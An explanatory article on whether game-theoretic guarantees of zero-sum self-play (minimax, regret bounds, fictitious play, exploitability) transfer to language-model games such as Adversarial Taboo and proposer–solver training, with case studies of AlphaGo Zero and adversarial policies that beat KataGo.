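# Do the guarantees of zero-sum self-play carry over to language games and proposer–solver training?

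## What are self-play, adversarial language games and proposer–solver loops?

Self-play trains a program by having it play against current or past copies of itself. The program and its opponent both start out weak and improve together. The training needs no teacher and no record of expert games. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists Go, chess, poker and video games among the areas where self-play has produced strategies beyond human expertise. More recently, researchers have begun to train language models in similar ways, by having a model play word games against itself or set itself problems and then try to solve them.

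The older work on games has a mathematical backing that the newer work may lack. In finite two-player games where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, certain forms of self-play provably approach a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. How much of that guarantee carries over to language is harder to determine than it looks, partly because people mean different things by the guarantee. Answering the question first requires some vocabulary from game theory.

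### Games, strategies and exploitability

In mathematics, a two-player game consists of a set of strategies for each player and a rule that gives each player a number, the payoff, for every pair of strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, the payoff is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A strategy is a complete plan, so in Go it has to fix a move for every position that could come up. A pure strategy, such as "always rock", involves no randomness, while a mixed strategy picks among pure strategies with set probabilities, such as one in three each for rock, paper and scissors.

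A game is zero-sum if the two players' payoffs always add up to zero, as in rock-paper-scissors. Chess scored as 1, ½ and 0 is constant-sum, which is equivalent to zero-sum because subtracting half a point from every score makes the total zero without changing the players' incentives. The Prisoner's Dilemma is neither zero-sum nor constant-sum. In the version that Zhang and colleagues give, two suspects each confess or lie. If both lie, they serve two years each. If both confess, they serve seven each. If only one confesses, that suspect serves one year and the other serves eight. The total can be four, fourteen or nine years, so the players can gain or lose together.

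A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Two players who both mix rock, paper and scissors evenly are in equilibrium. So are two prisoners who both confess, because either one who switched to lying would serve eight years instead of seven. Both prisoners would be better off if both lied, so an equilibrium does not guarantee a good result.

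An equilibrium strategy guarantees much more in a two-player zero-sum game. If the game is finite, it has a value, which is the average payoff each side can secure whatever the other does. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy is sure of getting at least that value on average, as *Easy as ABCs* (2024) states in its appendix. This is the modest sense in which a strategy can be "unbeatable". For example, someone who plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock, although paper would have won every round. And if the rules favour one side, a player on the other side may play perfectly and still lose more often than not.

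Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this standard. It is the amount the strategy loses, relative to the value of the game, against its best possible opponent. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) writes it, for player 1's strategy σ₁, as

ε₁(σ₁) = b₂(σ₁) − v₂,

where b₂(σ₁) is the most that player 2 can earn against σ₁ and v₂ is what player 2 earns in equilibrium. Take a player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. The best reply is to play paper always, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 0.25. For "always rock" it is 1, and for the even mixture 0.

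Papers differ in how they report the figure for a pair of strategies. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) adds the amounts that each player could gain by deviating, while *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) averages them. Two of the rock-heavy players just described would score 0.5 under the first convention and 0.25 under the second. Under both, a score of zero means that the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

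Rock-paper-scissors is also the standard example of a cyclic game: paper beats rock and scissors beat paper, but scissors lose to rock. In a transitive game, a player who beats an opponent also beats everyone that opponent beats, so strategies can be ranked from worst to best. A program that learns through self-play to beat its latest copy is certain to have improved only if the game is transitive.

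### How a language model learns from a score

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by drawing one token after another. In reinforcement learning, a program gives the model a prompt, the model writes one or more texts, and a verifier scores each one. The verifier may be the rules of a game, a run of a program, a proof checker, a vote or another model. The training procedure then adjusts the network to make high-scoring texts more likely and low-scoring texts less likely, and the cycle repeats. If a model tries a sum eight times and gets it right three times, the update makes whatever it wrote in those three attempts more likely. This doesn't require a worked solution. Most recipes also limit how much a single update can change the model.

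A "policy" in reinforcement learning is what game theorists call a "strategy". A language model that draws its words at random is a mixed strategy of a sort, since the same prompt can lead to many different replies. In self-play, the score of a text depends on what the other player wrote. The other player is a copy of the same network, so the task changes as the model learns.

### Three settings side by side

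The systems compared below illustrate three different uses of the word "self-play". *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes training open language models on a word game called Adversarial Taboo. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposer–solver loop in which a model writes short programs and answers questions about them.

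| | Go | Adversarial Taboo | Loop on short programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | One network with a search procedure, playing both Black and White | A language model as attacker, a copy of it as defender | One language model, as proposer and as solver |
| Moves | A stone on the 19×19 board, or a pass | Any text | Proposer: a program with an input. Solver: the missing output, input or program |
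| Who scores | The rules of Go, applied by a program | A script that looks for the secret word | Python, by running the program |
| Payoffs | +1 to the winner, −1 to the loser | +1 to the winner, −1 to the loser, 0 each for a draw | Solver: 1 if right. Proposer: a separate reward for useful tasks |
| What ends a round | Both players pass, one resigns, or the game reaches 722 moves | Someone says the secret word, the defender guesses, or the turns run out | Python has checked the solver's answer |

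Go is the clearest case because both players see the whole board and the whole history, making it a game of perfect information, and the scoring rule used in training gives a definite result for any final position. AlphaGo Zero began with random play. The best version of the network so far produced the training games, and a new version replaced it only after winning more than 55 per cent of a 400-game match against it. Silver and colleagues described their approach as "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information".

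Adversarial Taboo comes from *Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* (Yao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019). The paper uses "language games" to mean games played with language, not Wittgenstein's philosophical notion. In Adversarial Taboo, the attacker receives a secret word and tries to make the defender say it in conversation. The defender tries to work out the word and has one chance to name it. In one example, the word is "banana" and the attacker opens by asking for a fruit recommendation. The defender suggests an apple, so the attacker has to steer closer, at the risk of giving the word away.

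Cheng and colleagues print games that show both ways of losing. When the secret word was "momentum", the attacker asked what keeps a ball moving in the same direction, and the defender lost by answering "its momentum". When it was "panda", the attacker kept giving clues, including bamboo, until the defender named the animal and won. Because only one player knows the word, this is a game of imperfect information, closer to poker than to Go.

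Cheng and colleagues changed the rules of the original game by Yao and colleagues. The original let play continue after a wrong guess, but in the version used for training, a wrong guess loses the game. The original also had a judge, built from two small language models, to check that each utterance was fluent and relevant to the conversation. The training version dropped that check and kept a script that matches word forms. Scoring therefore takes little compute and is hard to dispute, but the players can talk nonsense.

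Yao and colleagues also ran an early experiment that shows why a high win rate does not imply low exploitability. They tested hand-designed strategies against each other, with question-answering systems as defenders. Against one such system, an attacker that asked direct questions won 99.5 per cent of games when the defender simply answered, but 39.7 per cent when the defender tried to guess the target word. An attacker that hid its aim in related topics won 70.8 per cent, which fell to 55.7 per cent against a more guarded defender. Each figure measures one pairing, so none measures how a strategy would do against the best possible opponent.

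The loop on programs looks less like a game. Suppose the proposer writes a program that reverses a list and then drops the first item, together with the input [3, 1, 2]. Python runs the program and gets [1, 3]. In one kind of task, the solver sees the program and the input and has to predict the output. In a second, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that fits. Here [3, 1, 9] is as good an answer as the original input, since Python only checks that the output matches. In a third, the solver sees some input-output pairs and a short description, and has to write a program that also works on pairs it has not seen.

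Before any of this, Python checks that the proposed program runs without error, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same output twice. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds, but whether that makes the two opponents is a separate question.

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), an independent study of the same system, also calls it self-play because a single model both proposes and solves. Zhao and colleagues compare it with AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero, because both learn without human supervision. That comparison is about where the training data come from, whereas the theorems on zero-sum games are about how the payoffs are arranged. Despite the label "zero data", Zhao and colleagues started from language models that had undergone ordinary pretraining, while AlphaGo Zero started from random weights.

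### Two meanings of "the guarantee transfers"

The claim that self-play's guarantee carries over to language models could mean that training approaches an unbeatable strategy in the game being played. Liu and Wang (2026) make this kind of claim about Go in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, where they write that their program learns a Nash equilibrium policy. This is a claim about exploitability. Support for it would come from a proof whose conditions hold, or from a determined search that finds no opponent able to beat the strategy.

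The other possible meaning is that playing the game makes the model better at reasoning in general. This is the goal of most of the language-model papers. Cheng and colleagues report gains on a broad range of reasoning benchmarks, and *SPIRAL* (2025) states in its subtitle that self-play on zero-sum games "incentivizes reasoning". Zhao and colleagues write that "general reasoning skills can emerge" without human-curated data aimed at the domain. Only tests on tasks outside the training can settle such claims.

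No theorem about games guarantees general reasoning skill. A Nash equilibrium depends on the strategies and payoffs of one game, which do not include school mathematics. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random with equal probability, which requires no reasoning.

The rules of Adversarial Taboo, as Cheng and colleagues scored it, give reason to doubt that a richer game would close the gap, even though playing it well seems to require knowledge and inference. A defender who answers every question with "not that" cannot lose, because the list of secret words leaves out common function words and the defender never makes a wrong guess. If the attacker also says "not that" on every turn, the defender learns nothing about the secret word. A blind guess among tens of thousands of words would almost certainly lose, so the best the defender can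 do is draw. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so this pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium with an exploitability of exactly zero, although it requires no reasoning.

The sample games that Cheng and colleagues print look nothing like this, and a working relevance check like the one in the original game would rule it out. But two players stonewalling each other would satisfy a theorem that promised convergence to equilibrium in this game. Conversely, such training may make a model better at mathematics while leaving it easy to beat in the game itself, because a benchmark score does not measure exploitability.

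## What does self-play guarantee in a two-player zero-sum game?

The guarantee starts from a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. Write a finite game as a table A with one row for each of player 1's pure strategies and one column for each of player 2's, where each entry is the amount that player 2 pays player 1. If player 1 picks rows with probabilities x and player 2 picks columns with probabilities y, the average payment is xᵀAy, which is every entry multiplied by the probability of landing on it, all added up. The minimax theorem states that

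max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy).

On the left, player 1 announces a mixture first and player 2 picks the most damaging reply. On the right, player 2 announces first. In rock-paper-scissors without mixing, whoever announces first loses, so the left side would be −1 and the right side 1. With mixing, both sides are 0, because a player who announces "one third each" averages 0 against any reply. This shared number is the value of the game.

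A strategy that reaches the maximum on the left guarantees at least the game's value against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy's probabilities, has unlimited computing power and plays in a style that never came up in training. As the earlier examples showed, it doesn't guarantee the largest win against weak opponents, or skill at anything else.

The theorem also doesn't show how two players could find such a strategy by playing each other. Explaining that requires the idea of regret.

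### From low regret to equilibrium

Suppose two players play a game for T rounds and adjust their strategies as they go. A player's regret is the difference between what the best single fixed strategy in hindsight would have earned and what the player actually earned. If an opponent at rock-paper-scissors played rock six times, paper twice and scissors twice, the best fixed strategy was to play paper every round, which would have won six rounds and lost two for a payoff of 4. A player who earned 1 has a regret of 3. A player has low regret if their regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows.

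If both players have low regret, their average strategies approach equilibrium. To prove this, let x̄ and ȳ be the average strategies of players 1 and 2 over the T rounds. Let b₁(ȳ) be the most player 1 can earn per round against ȳ, and b₂(x̄) the most player 2 can earn per round against x̄. Let S be player 1's total payoff, so player 2's total is −S.

Any fixed strategy earns the same total against player 2's actual sequence of strategies as it would against ȳ played T times. Player 1's best fixed strategy in hindsight would therefore have earned T·b₁(ȳ), and player 2's would have earned T·b₂(x̄). The two regrets are

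R₁ = T·b₁(ȳ) − S

R₂ = T·b₂(x̄) + S.

Adding them removes S, and dividing by T gives

(R₁ + R₂)/T = b₁(ȳ) + b₂(x̄).

The right-hand side is the combined exploitability of the two average strategies. A strategy's exploitability is the payoff of the best reply to it minus what the replying player earns in equilibrium. The two equilibrium payoffs are v and −v, so they cancel in the sum. Neither strategy's exploitability can be negative, so each is at most (R₁ + R₂)/T.

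The literature often calls this sum the duality gap, as *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) does. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) presents the link between regret and equilibrium as well known, and *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) credits it to Freund and a colleague in 1999.

The proof also gives the rate at which exploitability falls. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) shows that plain gradient descent has regret of order √T after T rounds in two-by-two games whose only equilibrium mixes both moves. If each player's regret were exactly √T, the combined exploitability would be 2/√T, which is 0.02 after 10,000 rounds and 0.002 after a million, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many rounds.

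The proof can remove S only because the players' payoffs are opposed. If a round could leave both players better off, their totals would no longer cancel, and their average strategies could stay far from equilibrium even if neither player had any regret.

### Fictitious play

The oldest procedure of this kind is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1949 and published in 1951 as a computer algorithm for solving zero-sum games. In every round, each player plays a best response to how often the opponent has used each move so far. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average payoffs converge to the value of the game (*Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, lecture notes, 2018). The exploitability of the average strategies also goes to zero.

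Fictitious play doesn't have low regret against every opponent, because an opponent who can predict its next move can beat it repeatedly. But when both players use it, Robinson's theorem and the equation above imply that their total regret per round goes to zero.

Convergence can take a very long time. Robinson's proof implies only that the exploitability after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)), where m and n are the numbers of moves. With ten moves each, the exponent is −1/18, so halving the exploitability could take about 260,000 times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate was t^(−1/2), which would require only four times as many. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, refuted this for the case where an adversary decides how the players break ties. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking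 Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, then showed that the rate is no better than t^(−1/3) in a ten-by-ten game with no ties after the first round. Karlin's rate does hold for generalised rock-paper-scissors if both players start the same way and use the same tie-breaking rule, according to *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026).

### Cycling and averaging in rock-paper-scissors

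In the simplest form of self-play, the learner plays the best response to its latest copy, not to the average of all its past play. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with rock switches to paper, then scissors, then back to rock, and repeats this cycle forever. Each copy always plays a single move, so its exploitability stays at 1, the highest possible, however long training continues. A chart of win rates against the previous version would still look like steady progress, because each copy beats the one before it.

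The average of this play does tend to one third each. Someone who drew one of the 300 copies at random before each game would play the equilibrium strategy.

Fictitious play cycles too, but more and more slowly. If both players start with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors, they play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on.

| Rounds so far | Times each player has played rock, paper, scissors | Exploitability of the average | Exploitability of the latest move |
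|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1, 3, 5 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 36 | 8, 12, 16 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 100 | 40, 27, 33 | 0.07 | 1 |

Averaging alone does not guarantee an equilibrium. Suppose a win with rock is worth 2 points instead of 1. The best replies stay the same, so a learner that replies to its latest copy still cycles evenly through the three moves and averages one third each. But the equilibrium is now a quarter rock, a half paper and a quarter scissors. Against the even mixture, an opponent who always plays rock wins 2 points a third of the time and loses 1 point a third of the time, for an average gain of 1/3 of a point per round, however long the learner trains.

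The reason is that their regret per round doesn't shrink. Two copies that move in step draw every round, whereas always playing rock would have earned each of them about 1/3 per round, so their total regret grows in proportion to T. Fictitious play would find the right mixture here, because it responds to the opponent's average play so far, and rock does well against that average.

### Why the last policy need not inherit the guarantee

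The theorems above concern average strategies, but developers normally deploy the last network from training, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. Even when the learners have low regret, their last strategies can behave differently from their averages. Multiplicative weights, for example, is a standard low-regret algorithm that adjusts the probability of each move by a factor that depends on how well the move has done. Bailey and Piliouras found in 2018 that when two such learners play each other, their current strategies drift away from an equilibrium that uses every move, towards strategies that almost never use some of them, even though the averages converge. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020), which recounts this result, shows that the last strategies keep oscillating for a broad class of low-regret algorithms when the players see only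 each other's moves, not the probabilities behind them.

Deploying the average instead is possible but awkward. The right procedure, as Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, is to draw one of the past policies at random at the start of each game and use it until the game ends. This requires either storing every policy or training another network to imitate the mixture. Averaging the weights of 300 neural networks wouldn't work, because it doesn't average their behaviour.

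### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee that self-play approaches an unbeatable strategy in a two-player zero-sum game therefore depends on five conditions:

- Each player has a finite number of pure strategies. In an infinite game, there may be no value to secure.
- The payoffs are exactly opposed. Lloyd Shapley found a variation on rock-paper-scissors in 1964 that is not zero-sum and in which fictitious play never converges to an equilibrium.
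- The scoring is correct. The learners approach an equilibrium of the game that the scorer defines, which may differ from the game that the designer had in mind.
- The players' total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.
- The strategy in use is the average over the rounds, unless a separate proof covers the last one.

The argument doesn't require perfect information, so it applies to poker as well as chess. It would also apply to a word game that met the conditions.

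However, finiteness by itself may not help much. Tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 behaviourally distinct pure strategies, according to *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020). No one could fill in a payoff table that large, so practical algorithms have to exploit the structure of the game. Counterfactual regret minimisation, for instance, keeps regret low separately at each information state, which is everything a player knows when making a decision. With suitable weighting, this keeps regret low across the whole game.

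### When the latest copy is a good enough opponent

Training an agent against its latest copy and then deploying the final version generally doesn't meet the conditions on regret and averaging, but it has worked very well in chess and Go. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) attributes this success to the structure of those games.

They write φ(v, w) for how well agent v does against agent w, which is positive when v wins. They call a game transitive if each agent has a rating f such that φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w), a stricter definition than usual. In such a game, any change that improves an agent's result against one opponent improves it against all of them, so it doesn't matter which opponent the agent trains against.

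One could then train against a single fixed opponent. Self-play becomes useful when the probability of winning follows an S-shaped curve in the rating difference, as in the Elo system for chess players. A learner that beats a weak opponent nearly every time gets almost no signal about how to improve, so it helps to train against a copy of itself, which is always well matched. But Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play still assumes transitivity.

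In a cyclic game, every agent's wins and losses average to zero over all possible opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the type they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and note that few games are purely one or the other. A learner can therefore keep beating its predecessor by cycling through strategies without improving on the transitive part.

Colonel Blotto is a highly cyclic game in which each player divides limited resources between several contests. In experiments on this game and a continuous version of it, algorithms that trained each new agent against a mixture of earlier agents greatly outperformed self-play.

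It is hard to tell from a record of results whether a game has cycles. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was the better move. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that appears to be dominated may belong to a partly observed cycle. So even if each new copy of an agent does better than the last, that is only weak evidence that the final copy is hard to exploit.

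### The spinning top and populations of opponents

Czarnecki and colleagues propose that the games people enjoy playing are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents a strategy's overall strength, from hopeless to perfect, and the width at each height represents how much cycling there is among strategies of similar strength. The shape is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play perfectly and few ways to lose to everybody. It is wide in the middle, where many styles beat some rivals and lose to others.

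Part of this picture has been proved. In a long game, players can use their early moves to send messages. Suppose each strategy in a set begins by signalling its own identification number, and all of them share a table that lists who should beat whom. After exchanging numbers, the two players look up the result and play to win or lose accordingly. As long as both results are still possible at that point, the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one very long cycle. In Go, each player can send about 1,000 bits by placing stones on their own half of the board, so the game contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Tic-tac-toe has room for about 5.6 bits, which is enough for any pattern among 47 strategies.

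No sensible player would use such strategies, so the proof shows that long cycles exist but not that training will encounter them. It also doesn't show whether cycles get shorter as players approach perfect play.

If it does narrow, there is a good case for training against a population of opponents. Suppose a game has three beginner styles that beat each other in a cycle, and one expert style that beats all three. A learner that only has to beat its latest copy can cycle through the beginner styles forever, but one that has to beat all three at once must find the expert style.

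Czarnecki and colleagues prove a general version. They divide the strategies into clusters by computing a Nash equilibrium, removing the strategies it uses as one cluster, and repeating the process on the rest. If the training population contains an entire cluster, any new strategy that beats every member of the population must belong to a better cluster. Training should require fewer opponents at higher skill levels, where the clusters are smaller. By the same reasoning, a learner that starts by imitating good play, or that uses search, can skip the largest clusters.

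They tested the idea on nine games. For the games where they sampled the agents themselves, they used about 1,000 search programs of varying depth per game, some of which were trying to lose. A simulated learner started with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles, but above a critical size, the population reached the strongest strategy in almost all experiments. The critical size was one in a purely transitive game, and no size was enough in a purely cyclic game.

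The researchers chose which agents to sample in these experiments, and the sample may not have the same shape as the full game. The critical size is also unknown in advance, since computing it would require going through the entire game tree. So the spinning top helps explain why populations work in practice, but it doesn't give developers a guarantee they could check beforehand.

### Practice ahead of proof

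For about a decade, many researchers assumed that ordinary reinforcement learning in self-play would cycle and therefore fail in games of imperfect information. They instead built neural-network versions of algorithms with convergence proofs. Rudolph and colleagues recently tested how much the theory matters in practice by comparing three of these algorithms with generic policy-gradient methods, which make high-scoring actions more likely and are the usual way to train language models on a score.

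NFSP is based on fictitious play and ESCHER on counterfactual regret minimisation. PSRO is based on the double oracle method, which repeatedly solves the game restricted to the strategies found so far, then adds a strategy that is a best response to that solution. The generic methods were PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent. A seventh algorithm, R-NaD, is a less standard policy-gradient method.

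Magnetic mirror descent shows what the generic methods have in common. Its next policy is the π that maximises

E[q(A)] − α·KL(π, ρ) − (1/η)·KL(π, πₜ),

where q(A) is the value of an action, πₜ is the current policy, ρ is a fixed reference policy, and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term seeks reward, the second pulls the policy towards the reference, and the third limits the size of each step. When the reference is the uniform policy, the pull keeps the learner from settling on a single predictable move. PPO has similar ingredients: a bonus for randomness and a limit on how much the policy can change at once.

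The five test games were a version of Liar's Dice and four games on a three-by-three board in which the players can't see each other's pieces. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries to use an occupied cell loses the turn. Earlier work had mostly measured exploitability in much smaller games or pitted programs against each other, which can mislead when strategies beat one another in a cycle. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exploitability exactly. Their measure is half the combined exploitability, which equals the average payoff of the best possible opponent who plays each side half the time. A score of 0 means no opponent can do better than tie on average, and a score of 1 means some opponent wins every game.

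They ran 50 settings of each algorithm on each game with three random seeds, then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds. This made 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each. The theory-based algorithms did not outperform the generic ones. The table gives PPO's average payoff in direct matches, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Game | Information states (millions) | Value for player 1 | PPO against NFSP | PPO against ESCHER | PPO against PSRO |
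|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The generic methods performed almost equally well against each other, with no average payoff above 0.03 in any pairing. The exploitability scores followed a similar pattern to the direct matches.

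Poor tuning may be one reason for the earlier pessimism. The generic methods did best with a randomness bonus weighted between 0.05 and 0.2, but the default in seven popular software libraries is between 0 and 0.01. The theory-based algorithms lose their guarantee when a neural network replaces an exact calculation. For example, the proof for the double oracle method assumes exact best responses, but PSRO uses approximate ones learned by a network. In Abrupt Dark Hex, at least half of the PSRO settings ended with an exploitability of 1.

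The generic methods didn't reach equilibrium either. When Rudolph and colleagues checked their code, magnetic mirror descent had an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex after 10 million steps. A form of counterfactual regret minimisation that stores every probability in a table instead of using a neural network reached 0.0004 and 0.001 after 512 iterations. The paper's appendix gives a formula for exploitability without the halving, but a factor of two is small compared with this gap. Fictitious play in table form was still at 0.10 and 0.19 after 512 iterations, although it is proven to converge.

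Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have settled the matter. Four of their five games are much alike, they tested only one algorithm from each theory-based family, and preliminary experiments suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving with longer training. Still, the results are good evidence that self-play can produce strong policies without a convergence proof, and that a proof for the original algorithm is a poor predictor of how well a neural version will do.

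They could establish this only because their games are small enough for a computer to find the best possible opponent in under two minutes. In a game as large as Go, researchers have to search for an opponent that beats the policy, and a failed search doesn't prove that none exists.

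## Did self-play in Go deliver what the theory promises?

Self-play in Go produced programs far stronger than any human, but not unbeatable ones. Researchers later found weaknesses in the strongest programs that people can exploit without a computer's help. Go meets the theorems' conditions on the game, but the training does not meet their conditions on how the players learn.

### The AlphaGo Zero loop

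AlphaGo Zero uses a single neural network. It takes a board position with the recent history and outputs a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of who will win. Silver and colleagues trained it by repeating a cycle of searching, playing and learning.

Before each move of a training game, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. A simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play into the future. At each step it takes the move with the highest value of

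Q + k·p·√M/(1 + N),

where N is the number of earlier simulations that tried the move, M is the number that tried any move from that position, Q is the average evaluation of the positions the move led to, and k is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as N grows, so the results of the search gradually outweigh the network's first impression. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. This procedure is called Monte Carlo tree search.

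For the first 30 moves, the program picks each move with a probability π proportional to the number of simulations that tried it. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 10 per cent, but the positions after it looked good and 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations tried it. The search would then raise its probability to 75 per cent. After move 30, the program plays the move that the most simulations tried.

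When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. For each position, z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. The training procedure then samples positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π·log p + c·‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second, summed over all moves, pulls the network's probabilities towards those of the search. The third keeps the weights small. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search provides a better target for the network.

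AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had first been trained on human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Search accounted for much of this strength. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games, the full program scored 5,185 and the network without search scored 3,055. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that a generalised version, AlphaZero, reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours.

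Silver and colleagues noted that learning progressed smoothly, without the oscillations they had expected from earlier literature. *AlphaGo Zero*, an article by Silver and Hassabis (2017) for DeepMind's website, likewise describes a small improvement in each iteration. But an Elo rating gives each player a single number, so it can't show a cycle in which a weak player beats a strong one.

### Where Go fits the theory and the training does not

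Go is a two-player zero-sum game, and the 722-move limit in AlphaGo Zero's training makes it finite. Silver and colleagues also made the scoring exact by using the Tromp-Taylor rules in training, because human scoring is not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries. Because Go has perfect information, an optimal player never needs to randomise.

Silver and colleagues call their method a form of approximate policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating the current strategy and improving it. An exact version would reach perfect play in a finite game like Go. The first round of improvement would correct the last move from every position, the next round the move before it, and so on back to the start. But this would require visiting every position, and Go has roughly 10^170.

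AlphaGo Zero learns from the positions that arise in its own games and relies on the network to generalise to the rest. Random noise in the search gives every legal move some chance of being tried, but a strategy that gains an advantage only after a hundred unusual moves may never come up. There is no proof that the process converges with a neural network. The search only approximates a best response, and neither the training opponent nor the final program is an average of past copies.

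### Training an opponent to measure exploitability

Nobody can compute the best possible opponent for a Go program, but researchers can train an adversary to play against it. If they freeze the program, it becomes part of the adversary's environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning can search for a strategy that beats it. The adversary's win rate gives a lower bound on the program's exploitability, because the best possible opponent would win at least as often.

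Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, applied this method to a replica of AlphaZero that they had trained at DeepMind. In Go, the adversary learned to beat the replica however much the replica searched, although the exploit took longer to find when the replica searched more. The adversary steered the game towards final positions that the replica's network misjudged. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the replica the win, but the computer rules counted those stones.

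In chess, the adversary failed against every version of the replica that had trained for at least 100,000 updates. Yet the replica was not a perfect player, since it could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues suspect that their adversary never won a game by chance and so had no wins to learn from. An attack may therefore fail because the attacker is weak.

A high exploitability score is also hard to interpret in these games. As Timbers and colleagues point out, a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as one that always resigns. They suggest looking at how much training an adversary needs as well as how often it wins.

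### How a weak player beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's training loop is much like AlphaGo Zero's, and the version they attacked took more than 15,000 GPU-days to train.

Their adversaries trained in a similar loop with two changes. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could query this network on any position but had no access to its weights. An untrained adversary would lose almost every game to KataGo, so the researchers started it against early versions of the program and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

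The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Its training used 0.13 per cent as much compute as KataGo's. The adversary secured one corner and left a few stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed too early, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, KataGo got no points for an area that still contained enemy stones. KataGo had trained under those rules, so its losses were more than a technicality.

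Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while it could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. A second adversary, trained against the patched program, exposed a more serious weakness by luring KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

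This "cyclic" adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82 per cent of 50 games at a million positions per move and 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million, a setting that takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

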